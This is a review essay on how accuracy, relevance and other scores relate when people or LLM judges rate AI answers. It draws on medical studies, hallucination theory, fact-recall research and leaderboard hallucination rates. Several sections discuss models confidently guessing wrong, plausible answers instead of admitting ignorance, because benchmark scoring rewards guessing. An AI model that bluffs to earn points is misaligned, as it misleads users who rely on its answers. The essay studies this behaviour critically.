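Completeness, practicality and safety correlate more strongly with each other than with correctness. For example, GPT-5.4's English answers to six questions about damaged file systems all scored 5 out of 5 for completeness but averaged 3.67 for correctness.

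There are two reasons to expect a stronger link between correctness and completeness than the table shows. An answer must cover nearly all the important technical points to get the top mark for correctness, so that mark partly measures completeness. Combining all six models should also raise the correlation, because GPT-5.4 generally did best on both scores and Llama 4 generally did worst.

The judge saw the technician's solution only when it rated correctness. It based the other three scores on just the question and the response, so it could easily have mistaken wrong advice for complete and practical advice. The low correlations between correctness and the other scores may therefore come partly from what the judge was shown. People who ask for repair advice don't have a technician's solution either, and the low correlations suggest that they can't rely on thorough, usable instructions being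 right. However, all the scores come from one LLM judge, with no human ratings to compare them with.

The relationship between correctness and safety also varies between models. In data recovery, Llama 4's advice was relatively safe despite low correctness, because it tended to be cautious but not very informative. Telling someone to stop using a failing drive, for instance, is safe but doesn't recover the files.

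### When experts rate both

In medical studies, experts often rate answers for accuracy and relevance, but many of these studies have too few bad answers to show how the two are related. *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 30 common questions about pectus excavatum, or sunken breastbone, in children. Six surgeons rated all 150 answers from 1 to 6, and every model averaged more than 4.9 for accuracy, completeness and relevance.

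Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score for accuracy (5.39) and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest for relevance (5.42). Qwen 3.7 had the lowest relevance score (4.94) but was not clearly less accurate than most of the others. The surgeons deducted relevance marks for unnecessary information, so an answer could address the question and still score low.

Shi and colleagues don't report a correlation between accuracy and relevance, and their data would make a strong one hard to detect. The surgeons' average ratings had a reliability of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.69 for relevance. By the standard attenuation formula, even a perfect correlation would appear as only about 0.62.

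Relevance isn't always the score that varies least. In *Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines*, which tested five models on a rare thyroid cancer, the models differed more in relevance (an effect size of 0.51) than in accuracy (0.185). All five gave a substantive answer to all 70 questions, even though the prompt allowed "I don't know". In *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*, models specialised in biomedicine gave less relevant responses than general-purpose ones when asked to design studies of drug effects.

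Counting the faults in bad answers gives a more direct picture. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models*, examined 100 cases in which GPT-4 had given a faulty explanation for its diagnoses. They compared a standard method, which samples several lines of reasoning and keeps the most consistent result, with their own method, which also checks each diagnosis against the symptoms it usually causes. These are the average counts over five runs:

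| Fault | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| At least two pieces of evidence missing | 89 | 76 |
| Medically false statement | 17 | 8.2 |
| Evidence of low relevance | 15.4 | 10.8 |

Reviewers found no irrelevant evidence in about 85% to 89% of the faulty explanations. Most had left something out. "Low relevance" here means that the evidence had little bearing on the diagnosis, so an explanation with this fault could still be about the right patient and disease. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of the explanations with false statements also contained irrelevant evidence, so we can't tell whether these two faults go together.

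### Ratings that rise and fall together

*Expert-rated accuracy and safety of patient-facing dental radiology responses* provides the strongest evidence that accuracy and relevance go together. Across 60 responses from three AI systems, the two had a correlation of 0.86, so the less accurate responses were usually less relevant as well.

The same evaluators' scores for accuracy and safety were almost perfectly correlated (0.985). Their general impression of each response may have influenced both scores (the halo effect), but it can't have influenced all scores equally, because accuracy had a correlation of only 0.47 with clarity and 0.45 with completeness. Differences between the three systems may also have contributed to the high correlation, since the calculation combined all their responses.

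This last explanation can't account for the results of *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions*, which looked at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini separately. Within each model's answers, the correlations among accuracy, completeness and "clinical relevance" were between 0.42 and 0.76. But a doctor could reasonably take "clinical relevance" to mean usefulness for a patient's care, and would then give wrong information a lower score even if it answered the question.

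In the lung cancer study, answer length had no significant relationship with accuracy for ChatGPT or Gemini, and Claude's longer answers tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.32). This makes it more likely that long answers did better in the Colombian study partly because they were scored against a reference.

Another medical study gives some support to the idea that relevance and accuracy fail separately. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* compared three models' answers to the same 30 questions about recovery from back surgery. The models' relevance scores tended to rise and fall on the same questions, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.59 between pairs of models, compared with only 0.07 to 0.38 for accuracy. Some questions seem to have drawn less relevant answers from all three models, while each model seems to have made its factual errors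 on different questions. If the two faults usually had the same cause, we would expect more similar patterns, although unreliable accuracy ratings could also explain the difference.

### Accurate answers that miss the point

An answer can also be more accurate than it is relevant. *Benchmarking large language models for materials synthesis* (Yanguas-Gil, Dearing and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on atomic layer deposition, a way of building very thin films from reactive gases. Seven experts gave 236 reviews of its answers to 70 questions. The average score was 3.9 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.7 for relevance. At least one expert gave a below-average mark for relevance on 40% of the questions, compared with 26% for accuracy.

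The experts defined relevance strictly. They wanted the model to pick the most relevant example from many, such as the process laboratories most commonly use for a given material. GPT-4o often listed several chemicals as if they were interchangeable, or gave a wide range where an expert would give a value. Many of these statements were true but didn't help someone decide what to do. Such answers would probably have scored well in the Colombian study, where relevance meant only that the answer addressed the question.

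Relevance scores were lower on questions the experts considered difficult (p = 0.016), while accuracy scores were lower on questions that called for a specific answer (p = 0.007). The accuracy result matches the Colombian one, where questions about a single judge or article were among the hardest.

*Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from a collection of laws and policies. The system's average relevance score was 0.92 on questions about a single country or organisation, but 0.75 on questions that compared several jurisdictions. When it found documents for only one of the places in a comparison, it reported this limitation instead of inventing the rest, so its answer was faithful to the documents but covered only part of the question.

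### Which tasks separate relevance from accuracy?

Wrong answers should stay relevant most often when a model can address a question without knowing the answer. For example, any judge's name is a relevant answer to "Who wrote this ruling?" The Colombian results fit this well, at least for models working from memory. Nearly every wrong answer to such a question is probably on topic, although nobody in these studies counted how many are. The repair results similarly suggest that an answer's completeness and practicality can be separate from its correctness, but they don't cover relevance.

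Choosing the best way to make a thin film requires enough knowledge of the field to tell which of several true facts matter. Gaps in a model's knowledge can therefore lower relevance as well as accuracy, or even lower relevance first. Explaining a diagnosis also requires this kind of selection. For patient education, the expert ratings conflict. Where nearly all the answers are good, the ratings provide little evidence about the wrong ones, and the strong correlations in dentistry and lung cancer may depend on how the experts understood relevance.

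## Why does a model stay on topic when it lacks the fact?

The wording of a question usually contains most of what a model needs to give a relevant answer, but not the fact needed to make it correct. In the Colombian law test, a model can tell from the question about who wrote ruling T-323 of 2024 that the answer is a judge who was in office around that year. But it has to recall the name, Juan Carlos Cortés González, from its training or find it in a document.

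Suppose nine judges could have written the ruling, and a model has learned their names but not which rulings each one wrote. If it picks a name at random, its answer will be on topic every time and right one time in nine. A model that has learned even less could make up a Spanish-sounding name, which would still be a relevant answer.

Either model could instead reply "I don't know". Models often answer anyway because of how they learn and recall facts, and how developers grade their answers.

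### Why training produces plausible errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that some false answers follow from the statistics of training, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Their proof concerns *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to match the probabilities of text in a very large collection. The model this stage produces is called a base model.

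The proof compares writing a valid reply with recognising one:

1. Take all the plausible replies and divide them into valid ones and errors. The model gives each reply a probability, and its error rate is the total probability of the errors.
2. Now set a yes/no test: is this reply valid? Half the test items are valid replies, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random.
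3. Use the model to take the test. Count its answer as "valid" if it gives the reply a probability above 1 ÷ (number of errors), and as "error" otherwise.

The two error rates are then related:

Error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (valid replies ÷ errors) − δ

Here δ (delta) measures poor calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives the replies it accepts and those replies' share of the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better just by scaling the probabilities of those replies up or down.

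The formula holds because both ways of failing the test lead the model to write errors. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a fairly high probability, so it will sometimes write it. If a well-calibrated model rejects valid replies, it must give all replies below the threshold about as much total probability as the rejected valid replies have in the training text. When errors vastly outnumber valid replies, the valid ones can take up only a little of that probability, so most of it goes to errors.

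Suppose a model has learned that a birthday is one of 365 dates, but nothing about a particular person's. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%. If the model always names a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

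Birthdays are hard for a model to learn because they follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell a new word from the spelling of other words, but it can't work out your birthday from other people's. It has to have seen the fact in training, where many facts are rare. Kalai and colleagues measure this rarity with the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. Alan Turing used the same idea to estimate how much a sample has missed. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

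As a rule of thumb, a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least the singleton rate. The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability for N training examples, subtracts three terms:

Error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person, 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is about 18%. With a million examples it falls to about 8%, so the rule of thumb works best for very large training sets.

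### Why the errors look plausible

The wrong answers in the paper have the right form. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday as a day and month, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates. When asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, three popular models gave three wrong titles, including "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". The real title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. Each invented title is plausible for a computer scientist's dissertation, so a reader who didn't know the real one would have little reason to doubt it.

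However, the proof assumes this plausibility. It starts with a set of plausible replies and shows that the model must assign some probability to the false ones. Kalai and colleagues say that the main result still holds if we add nonsense to the set and count it as an error, so the proof alone can't explain why a model writes a wrong date instead of gibberish.

A model probably stays on topic because the form of an answer follows a pattern it can learn, even when the particular fact doesn't. Every birthday in the training text is a date, so a model can learn the form from millions of examples, though a given person's birthday may appear only once or never. The same applies to judges' names and article numbers. This explanation fits the paper's distinction between learnable rules and arbitrary facts, but it is an inference from the theory and not part of the proof.

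### What the theory assumes

The proof assumes that the training text is free of errors. The result for arbitrary facts also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail.

The birthday result also assumes that the answers are random and independent, which could make the minimum too high for some real facts. Real answers often have partial patterns. For instance, a model can rule out judges who had retired by 2024 and guess better than chance.

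The result also applies only to well-calibrated base models. Later training can reduce calibration, and OpenAI's plots show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before one such stage but less so afterwards. So these errors aren't inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

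Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, in which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 version fits our definition of accuracy better because it separates valid replies from errors. *Innovation* adds that models hallucinate in other ways, which would only raise the total.

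A model can also get a fact wrong after learning it, which is a more serious complication. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes two cases. In a *confabulation*, the model gives a wrong answer however we change the prompt or settings, probably because it lacks the fact or can't retrieve it. In a *semantic illusion*, the model gives a wrong answer but can also answer the same question, or one with the same meaning, correctly. A model that names the wrong judge when asked who "wrote" a ruling, but the right one when asked who "drafted" it, has evidently learned the fact, so the singleton rate can't explain its error.

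Some questions don't depend on recalling a rare fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. The word was in the prompt, and any number would have been on topic. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues attribute errors like DeepSeek-V3's to a model poorly suited to the task, partly because models process text in chunks of several letters.

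### How a model recalls a fact

Research on the inner workings of models suggests another reason why wrong answers keep the right form. A simple fact has a *subject*, a *relation* and an *attribute*. In "The Colosseum is in the country of Italy", the subject is the Colosseum, the relation is "is in the country of", and the attribute is Italy. The relation determines the type of answer, here a country, and the subject determines which country it is.

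*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J combine a subject, such as "Beats Music", with a relation, such as "is owned by". The researchers gave each model about 1,200 unfinished sentences like "Beats Music is owned by", which should end with "Apple". A model processes a sentence in layers, and at each layer the last position can take in information from the words before it. The researchers blocked this flow for a few layers at a time and measured how much less likely the answer became.

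Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, in earlier layers reduced it by 35% to 45%. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject.

Meanwhile, the model builds up a set of associations with the subject. GPT-J's strongest associations with the quarterback Joe Montana included "football", "NFL" and "retired". At the last position, the model then picks out the attribute that fits the relation. When Geva and colleagues replaced the subject's representation with one from an earlier layer, this step succeeded up to 50% less often. Doing the same to the other words had a weaker effect. This suggests that the model needs less processing to identify the type of answer than to find the answer itself.

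In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that the subject and relation also contribute separately to the answer. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, a small model, and measured how much each of its components raised the score of each possible next word. Some components took information mainly from the subject and raised the scores of words associated with it. Others took information mainly from the relation and raised the scores of many words of the right type. For a question about a capital city, for example, these components raised the scores of many cities in much the same way for every country.

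The model adds these contributions together. Here is a simplified example with invented scores for the sentence about the Colosseum:

| Next word | From the subject | From the relation | Total | Total without the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Italy ranks clearly first when both contributions are present. If the subject's contribution is missing, Italy and Spain are tied and Rome is no longer a candidate. The model would still name a country, but it could easily name the wrong one.

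Neither study shows that the relation's contribution dominates when the subject is unfamiliar. That is an inference, because Geva and colleagues included only sentences that the model completed correctly, and Chughtai and colleagues included only facts for which the right word was among the model's top ten. Both studies also used small models and simple facts. Chughtai and colleagues found preliminary signs that the relation's contribution depends more on the subject in larger models, so the contributions of the relation and the subject may be harder to separate in those models.

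### What happens when the subject is unfamiliar

*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tests models on unfamiliar subjects. Its artificial questions cover 15 relations and are designed so that the model can't know the answer and should decline. Any specific answer counts as a hallucination.

The paper's hypothesis is that some relations make it easier to produce an answer from nothing. A relation is *linear* if roughly the same simple formula turns the model's representation of any subject into its representation of the answer:

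Answer ≈ W × subject + b

Here W is a grid of numbers and b is a list of numbers, both fixed for each relation. The formula gives a result for any subject, including one the model has never seen. If a relation isn't linear, the model may have to store each answer separately, and then it has less to base an answer on when the subject is new.

In four models trained to follow instructions, relations that were more linear produced more invented answers, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. This extends the evidence to unknown subjects, which the recall studies left out. But the correlations can't rule out that linear relations may also differ in some other way that encourages guessing, such as how familiar they are.

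Models can also detect unfamiliar subjects. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified internal signals that indicate whether a model recognises a person or thing, such as an athlete or a film. Artificially strengthening these signals could make a model refuse questions about subjects it knew, or invent details in response to questions about unknown subjects that it would otherwise have refused. The signals disrupted the components that normally carry a subject's attributes to the end of the sentence, which is the last step of recall in Geva and colleagues' account.

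The researchers found these signals using a base model, but the same signals also controlled refusals in its chat version. This suggests that chat training used an existing mechanism. A model that invents a judge's name may therefore have an internal signal that marks the ruling as unfamiliar, although these experiments covered simple facts and don't show how the largest models handle legal questions.

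### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

If models can detect gaps in their knowledge, developers could train them to admit these gaps more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The expected score for a guess is therefore the probability that it is right, which is never lower than the score for declining to answer.

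On 90 questions like the one with nine possible judges, a model that picks one of the nine at random would score about 10. A model that admits it doesn't know would score 0, and so would one that names a city or a fruit. The scoring therefore both rewards guessing and keeps the guesses on topic, because only an answer of the right type can earn the point.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they checked used right-or-wrong scoring with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing false claims. A language model used as a grader may also mark a confident wrong answer as right.

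The argument shows which reply earns the most points on these tests, but not how much the tests influenced the training of any particular model. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that developers also use training methods that reduce hallucinations. They argue that a model that declines when unsure will score lower on most leaderboards than an otherwise identical model that guesses. Penalising wrong guesses would change this.

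Adding a search tool doesn't remove the incentive either. When a search fails to find the answer, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a firm that compares AI models, measures guessing separately from knowledge. It asks factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. There are 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and models answer in their own words. The test's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model didn't get right:

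Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

A model that declined every question it couldn't answer would score 0%, and one that always gave a wrong answer instead would score 100%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from October, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, report rates from 4% to 59%:

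| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

Each percentage is a share of the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the other 42%, and it gave wrong answers to about 5% of all the questions.

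Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Together with its hallucination rate of 50%, this implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. It therefore gave more right answers than Carbon, but also nearly four times as many wrong ones. Opus would rank first on a test that counted only right answers, but Carbon leads on net score by 54 to 48. Kalai and colleagues describe this pattern, although we can't tell how many of Opus's right answers were lucky guesses rather than the result of greater knowledge.

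Knowing more doesn't necessarily make a model guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest hallucination rate in the table, even though only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. Carbon answered 10 percentage points more questions correctly than Argon, but its hallucination rate was 11%, compared with Argon's 4%. Extra guessing is unlikely to explain most of Carbon's improvement. Its wrong answers rose by only about 2.5 percentage points, so the extra guesses would have to be right about 80% of the time to produce that gain.

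The tendency to guess can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had dropped from 92% in GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest rise in accuracy. Such a large drop with so little new knowledge suggests that the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains a model to respond when it is unsure. It also shows that a model that lacks the fact doesn't have to give a wrong answer.

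The test doesn't score relevance, so these figures can't show how many of the wrong answers were on topic.

### When relevance does fail

A model can stay on topic without the fact only if it has correctly identified what the user is asking. Sometimes the wording doesn't make that clear. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Someone who saw only the question and answer would find nothing wrong, so a relevance score might not reflect the problem.

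Misreading can be common even when the question is clear. Zhang and colleagues' annotators attributed about two in five failures on the Chinese university questions to misreading. Some of those answers may still have been on topic, because a model can misread one condition in a problem and get the rest right.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. This is one commentator's opinion, not a measurement. If it is right, knowing more facts and reasoning better won't necessarily make a model's answers more relevant.

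A model can also answer the question but ignore a condition attached to it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a birthday, but only if it knew the date. The model used the requested date format but ignored the "if you know". A grader who looked only at the question would call the answer relevant, while one who considered the whole request might not. Some tests measure this kind of failure separately. IFBench, which Artificial Analysis also runs, tests whether models follow 58 specific requirements for their output.

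The recall studies suggest how a model could find the right subject but give the wrong type of answer. Chughtai and colleagues found that the components that respond to the subject often raise the scores of facts irrelevant to the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them raised the score of "basketball". If this outweighed the contribution from the relation ("is from the country of"), the model would write something true of Jordan that didn't answer the question. The right answer usually scored highest in the cases they studied, so this is a possible cause of off-topic answers and not one they observed.

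Systems that look up documents or stored notes can also make errors because the search returns the wrong text, but even then the answer often stays on topic. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), a system had stored that a woman called Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The search instead returned a vaguer note that she writes on certain visits, and another about her postcard collection. When asked whether she would write from a distant resort, the model replied "maybe". The right answer was no, but "maybe" still addresses the question.

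*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) explains how a system that looks up information can stay on topic when it lacks the fact. Similarity search ranks passages by how similar they are to the question, so the top result can be on the right subject but lack the exact fact. The ranking also can't show that the fact is missing from the whole collection. The system may then fill the gap with a plausible value.

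The search may also return nothing useful. *MemGuard* (2026) has categories for two ways a model can then respond. It can ignore the retrieved text and answer from what it learned in training, or it can make up something that fits the kind of answer the question calls for. Either answer can be wrong and still on topic, like a guess made without documents.

A model is more likely to give an irrelevant answer when it relies on text about something else. If someone asks for a summary of ruling T-323 of 2024 and the search returns T-323 of another year, the model could summarise that ruling accurately and still fail to answer the question. A reader who didn't check the year might not notice that the summary was about the wrong case.

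## How much do raters and scoring methods shape these correlations?

Some of the correlations reported so far may come from the graders as much as from the answers. An automatic relevance score can be calculated without checking whether the answer is true, so it may show no link between relevance and accuracy where a stricter grader would find one. The halo effect can make correlations look stronger, because a rater's impression of one quality influences their scores for the others.

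### A relevance score that ignores the facts

Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, part of the documentation for a library of grading tools, describes a way to score relevance without a reference answer. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the same formula. The method works backwards from the answer:

1. A language model writes questions that the answer would fit, three by default.
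2. Another model turns each of these questions, and the user's real question, into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.
3. The score is the average similarity between the generated questions and the real one.

Relevancy = [cos(g₁, q) + cos(g₂, q) + … + cos(g_N, q)] ÷ N

cos(g, q) = (g · q) ÷ (length of g × length of q)

Here q is the embedding of the real question, each g is the embedding of a generated question, and N is the number of generated questions. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. It can fall to −1, but the scores usually lie between 0 and 1.

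The method assumes that it should be possible to work out a question from an answer that addresses it. Suppose a user asks where France is and what its capital is. The answer "France is in western Europe" leads only to questions about location, so it scores lower than an answer that also names Paris. The method can therefore detect an omission, but Ragas states that the method doesn't evaluate factual accuracy.

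Take the question "Who wrote ruling T-323 of 2024?" and the correct answer "Juan Carlos Cortés González wrote ruling T-323 of 2024." Now replace the judge's name with an invented one, such as Ana Torres. With made-up similarities, the scores might look like this:

| Generated question | Right name | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote ruling T-323 of 2024? | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Which judge was the author of ruling T-323 of 2024? | 0.95 | 0.95 |
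| Which 2024 ruling did [the named judge] write? | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average | 0.910 | 0.907 |

The first two questions ask for the name, so they don't contain it and are the same for both answers. Only the third contains the name, and the small difference there could just as easily favour the wrong answer.

On questions like this, the score can hardly correlate with accuracy. The relevance scores in the Colombian law study also didn't account for whether the answers were right, but a higher correlation was still possible. If models that didn't know the judge had discussed the subject of the ruling instead, their answers would have led to different questions and lower scores.

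The score also depends on wording. In the documentation's example, a user asks when the first Super Bowl was, and the answer is "The first superbowl was held on Jan 15, 1967". This is correct, complete and direct, but it scores only 0.917. An answer that gave just the date would probably score much lower, since a date alone could answer many different questions. These differences are unrelated to accuracy, so they weaken any correlation between the two scores.

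### What happens to "I don't know"

NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy* describes a separate program that copies the core logic of the Ragas score. The program also flags noncommittal answers, and sets the score to 0 if that flag accompanies every generated question. In the example above, the right name would score 0.910, the invented name 0.907 and "I don't know" 0.

This favours guessing even more than right-or-wrong scoring does. For example, the model that picks one of nine judges at random earns almost full marks every time.

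The rule for scoring refusals can also create a correlation. Suppose a model gives 45 right answers and 45 wrong ones, all relevant, and declines another 10 questions. If we count the 10 refusals as both irrelevant and not correct, phi between relevance and accuracy is 0.30. The whole correlation comes from the refusals, which contain no false statements, because relevance doesn't vary among the 90 answers.

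### When a language model labels relevance

Many studies ask an LLM judge for a relevance score instead. Research on search engines suggests that LLM judges often rate relevance higher than people do. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) compared nine language models' labels for 4,222 passages with those of trained human judges. The human judges labelled 33% of the passages relevant. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 labelled 53% relevant, Claude 3 Opus 61% and Command R+ 84%.

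Not every combination of model and prompt inflated relevance. GPT-4o labelled 32% of the passages relevant, and GPT-4's figure fell to 31% when the prompt also asked for an explanation. But among the stronger models, "relevant" labels matched human labels only 39% to 69% of the time, depending on the model and prompt, while "not relevant" labels matched 82% to 98% of the time.

Part of the disagreement is about what "relevant" means. In this test, a passage counted as relevant only if it contained at least some of the answer, so one that was on the right subject but didn't answer the query counted as not relevant. A model that labels such a passage relevant is using something closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

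Query words in a passage also seem to mislead the models. The passages that GPT-4 wrongly labelled relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected. Alaofi and colleagues then added query words to random and irrelevant passages, which strongly influenced the labels.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found similar problems in four small open models. The models' labels were higher than the human ones for 19% to 45% of passages on a yes/no scale and for 45% to 67% on a four-point scale. They were lower for at most 12%. The models often called irrelevant passages slightly or moderately relevant but seldom gave them the top label. They were also about as confident when wrong as when right, so a researcher couldn't find the bad labels by looking for low confidence.

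Yu and colleagues also rewrote passages while keeping their meaning, and the shorter versions got lower labels. In another test, they added a sentence to irrelevant passages. For the query "do goldfish grow", one added sentence mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of words that appear together. They conclude that the labels can be highly sensitive to length and to this kind of surface wording.

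These studies graded search results with models that are now old or were small, so the size of the inflation may not carry over to current judges of written answers. Still, a judge influenced by shared words could easily call the cooking answer relevant to the question about boiling water, because it contains "water", "boiling" and "mountain".

Labels that are too generous leave fewer low scores, which makes a ceiling effect worse. In the invented set of 200 answers, 6 were off topic and 4 of those contained a factual error. If a judge wrongly marks three of the six as on topic, two with a factual error and one without, phi falls from 0.14 to 0.10. The odds ratio barely changes (4.9 to 4.8), but it now depends on only three off-topic answers.

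### People agree on the better answer more than on the errors

Human raters can check facts, but they don't always find the same errors. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, collected 70 questions about medicines that hospital staff had sent to an advice centre in Hannover. Three doctors compared the centre's replies with replies from ChatGPT 3.5, without being told which was which. Their agreement varied greatly with what they had to judge:

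| What the doctors judged | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Which reply is better | 0.943 |
| Quality of information, from 1 to 5 | 0.789 |
| Whether the reply contains a factual error | 0.486 |
| Quality of language, from 1 to 5 | −0.160 |

A negative alpha means the doctors agreed less often than chance would predict. They almost always preferred the centre's reply, choosing ChatGPT's in only 3 of 210 votes. But a doctor with one year of experience found factual errors in 32 of ChatGPT's 70 replies, one with four years found them in 23, and a specialist with 23 years found them in 39. They sometimes also counted missing information as an error.

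If we treat alpha as a rough estimate of reliability, noise in the error labels alone would shrink a true correlation of 0.50 to about 0.35 (0.50 × √0.486). So even when raters agree strongly about which answer is better, the accuracy labels may be too noisy to study which failures occur together.

The doctors also correctly identified ChatGPT's replies as machine-written in 209 of 210 cases, possibly because these replies were typically more than twice as long as the centre's. A doctor's opinion of chatbots could therefore have influenced every score, though the low agreement on errors and language suggests that it didn't fully determine the scores.

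Raters can also base their score for one criterion on another. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators scored answers from four chatbots and explained their scores. Two analysts checked the explanations and found that they often didn't fit the criteria. In the first round, the evaluators sometimes based their correctness and relevance scores on depth, bias or consistency. If both scores partly measure depth, they will tend to rise and fall together, even if correctness and relevance are unrelated.

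For example, different evaluators gave the same answer about planning a train journey the lowest, middle and highest possible scores for relevance. Two of them complained that it lacked a timetable, which is a complaint about completeness. Oliveira and colleagues also found that the evaluators tended to reward long answers and answers with many references, regardless of the references' quality.

The evaluators belonged to the research team and had academic backgrounds, so inexperience with this kind of work is unlikely to explain the confusion. The study suggests a plausible reason for scores to move together, but it is small and qualitative, and it calculated no correlations that would show how much they do.

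### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Lay readers may rate the reasoning in wrong and right answers equally. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them an AI answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

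| What people saw | Agreed with right answer | Agreed with wrong answer | Justification rating, right answer | Justification rating, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

The ratings are out of 7. Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong. People accepted wrong answers especially often because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. The acceptance rates would probably be lower for ordinary questions.

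When people saw an explanation but no sources, they rated the justification for right and wrong answers almost the same on average, so the correlation between accuracy and rated justification was about zero. When they also saw sources, the averages and their spread imply a correlation of about 0.17. The explanations were the same in both cases, but the sources gave people something to check them against.

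The explanations did differ in quality. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, but none of the 12 for right answers did. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A careful grader who marked only these contradictions would get a phi of 0.38 between wrong answers and bad reasoning. With so few explanations, all three contradictions would fall among the wrong answers about 11% of the time by chance. The ratings from people without sources did not reflect this difference in quality.

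Some people noticed when an explanation was inconsistent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. They also rated the inconsistent explanations lower, but only by about half a point (5.13 compared with 5.59).

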